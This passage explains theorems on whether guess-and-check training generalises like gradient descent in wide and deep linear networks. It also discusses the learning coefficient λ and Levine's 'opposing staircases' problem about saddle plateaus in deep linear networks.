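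The paper's first theorem covers linear and tanh networks, among others. It shows that if the permitted training loss is fixed, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data as the network gets wider. In a very wide network, the entries of the random product behave like independent Gaussians, so conditioning on the measured directions provides no information about the rest. By contrast, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small initial weights succeeds in two-layer linear networks of any width, if the measurements are suitable.

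The second theorem gives the opposite result for depth. A product of many random square matrices is usually close to rank one after rescaling to a fixed overall size. If the true matrix also has rank one, guess-and-check in a linear network therefore generalises better as layers are added, and approaches perfect recovery of that matrix.

Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements showed both patterns. A rank-one matrix of this size has nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements can be enough for a learner that prefers low rank. Gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth tested, though less well with leaky ReLU neurons.

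The theorem about width agrees with the exact values of λ, which no longer depend on rank once the hidden layer of a linear network is wide enough. But the two results concern different limits, since Alexander and colleagues fix the training loss threshold and increase the width, whereas λ describes a fixed network as the tolerance shrinks. They acknowledge that, at any given width, a strict enough threshold might make guess-and-check generalise well. The theorem about depth also assumes a target of rank one, which happens to match what deep random products produce. Together the two theorems refute any claim that volume always explains generalisation, but they don't show which theorem's setting is closer to a practical network.

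### The opposing staircases problem

Levine proposes using deep linear networks to connect the Bayesian theory with gradient descent, because both are well understood for these networks. The loss falls in steps as training moves from saddle to saddle. Levine's open problem, "opposing staircases", is whether a suitable version of λ rises in steps at the same time. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also suggests studying degenerate critical points to explain the role of gradient-based training.

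The usual λ isn't defined at a saddle, so Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below, and finding the exponent with which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero.

The abx model with a true slope of one counts against this candidate. Near the saddle at the origin, the loss differs from its saddle value by about ab. The settings with |ab| at most ε have an area of about 4ε log(1/ε), so the exponent there is 1. At the perfect solutions the exponent λ is 1/2, so the exponent falls as the loss falls.

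The candidate also can't exceed 1 at any saddle. Some nearby weights have a higher loss than the saddle and others a lower one. Any line between the two groups must cross a region where the loss is within ε of the saddle's. Because the slope of the loss is limited, the part of the line inside that region has a length at least proportional to ε, so the region's volume shrinks no faster than ε. For a target of rank 4 in the network with four inputs, hidden units and outputs, the exponent would be at most 1 on every plateau and then jump to 8 at the end.

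A different definition treats each plateau as a perfect solution to a simpler problem, in which the target contains only the singular values learned so far. Chen and Murfet use a similar idea to explain why λ̂ works partway through training. For the same network, λ then rises from 6 to 8, increasing at every step but the last. With eight hidden units, λ stays at 8 throughout, while the loss still falls in steps. Under this definition, the answer to Levine's question therefore depends on the network's width.
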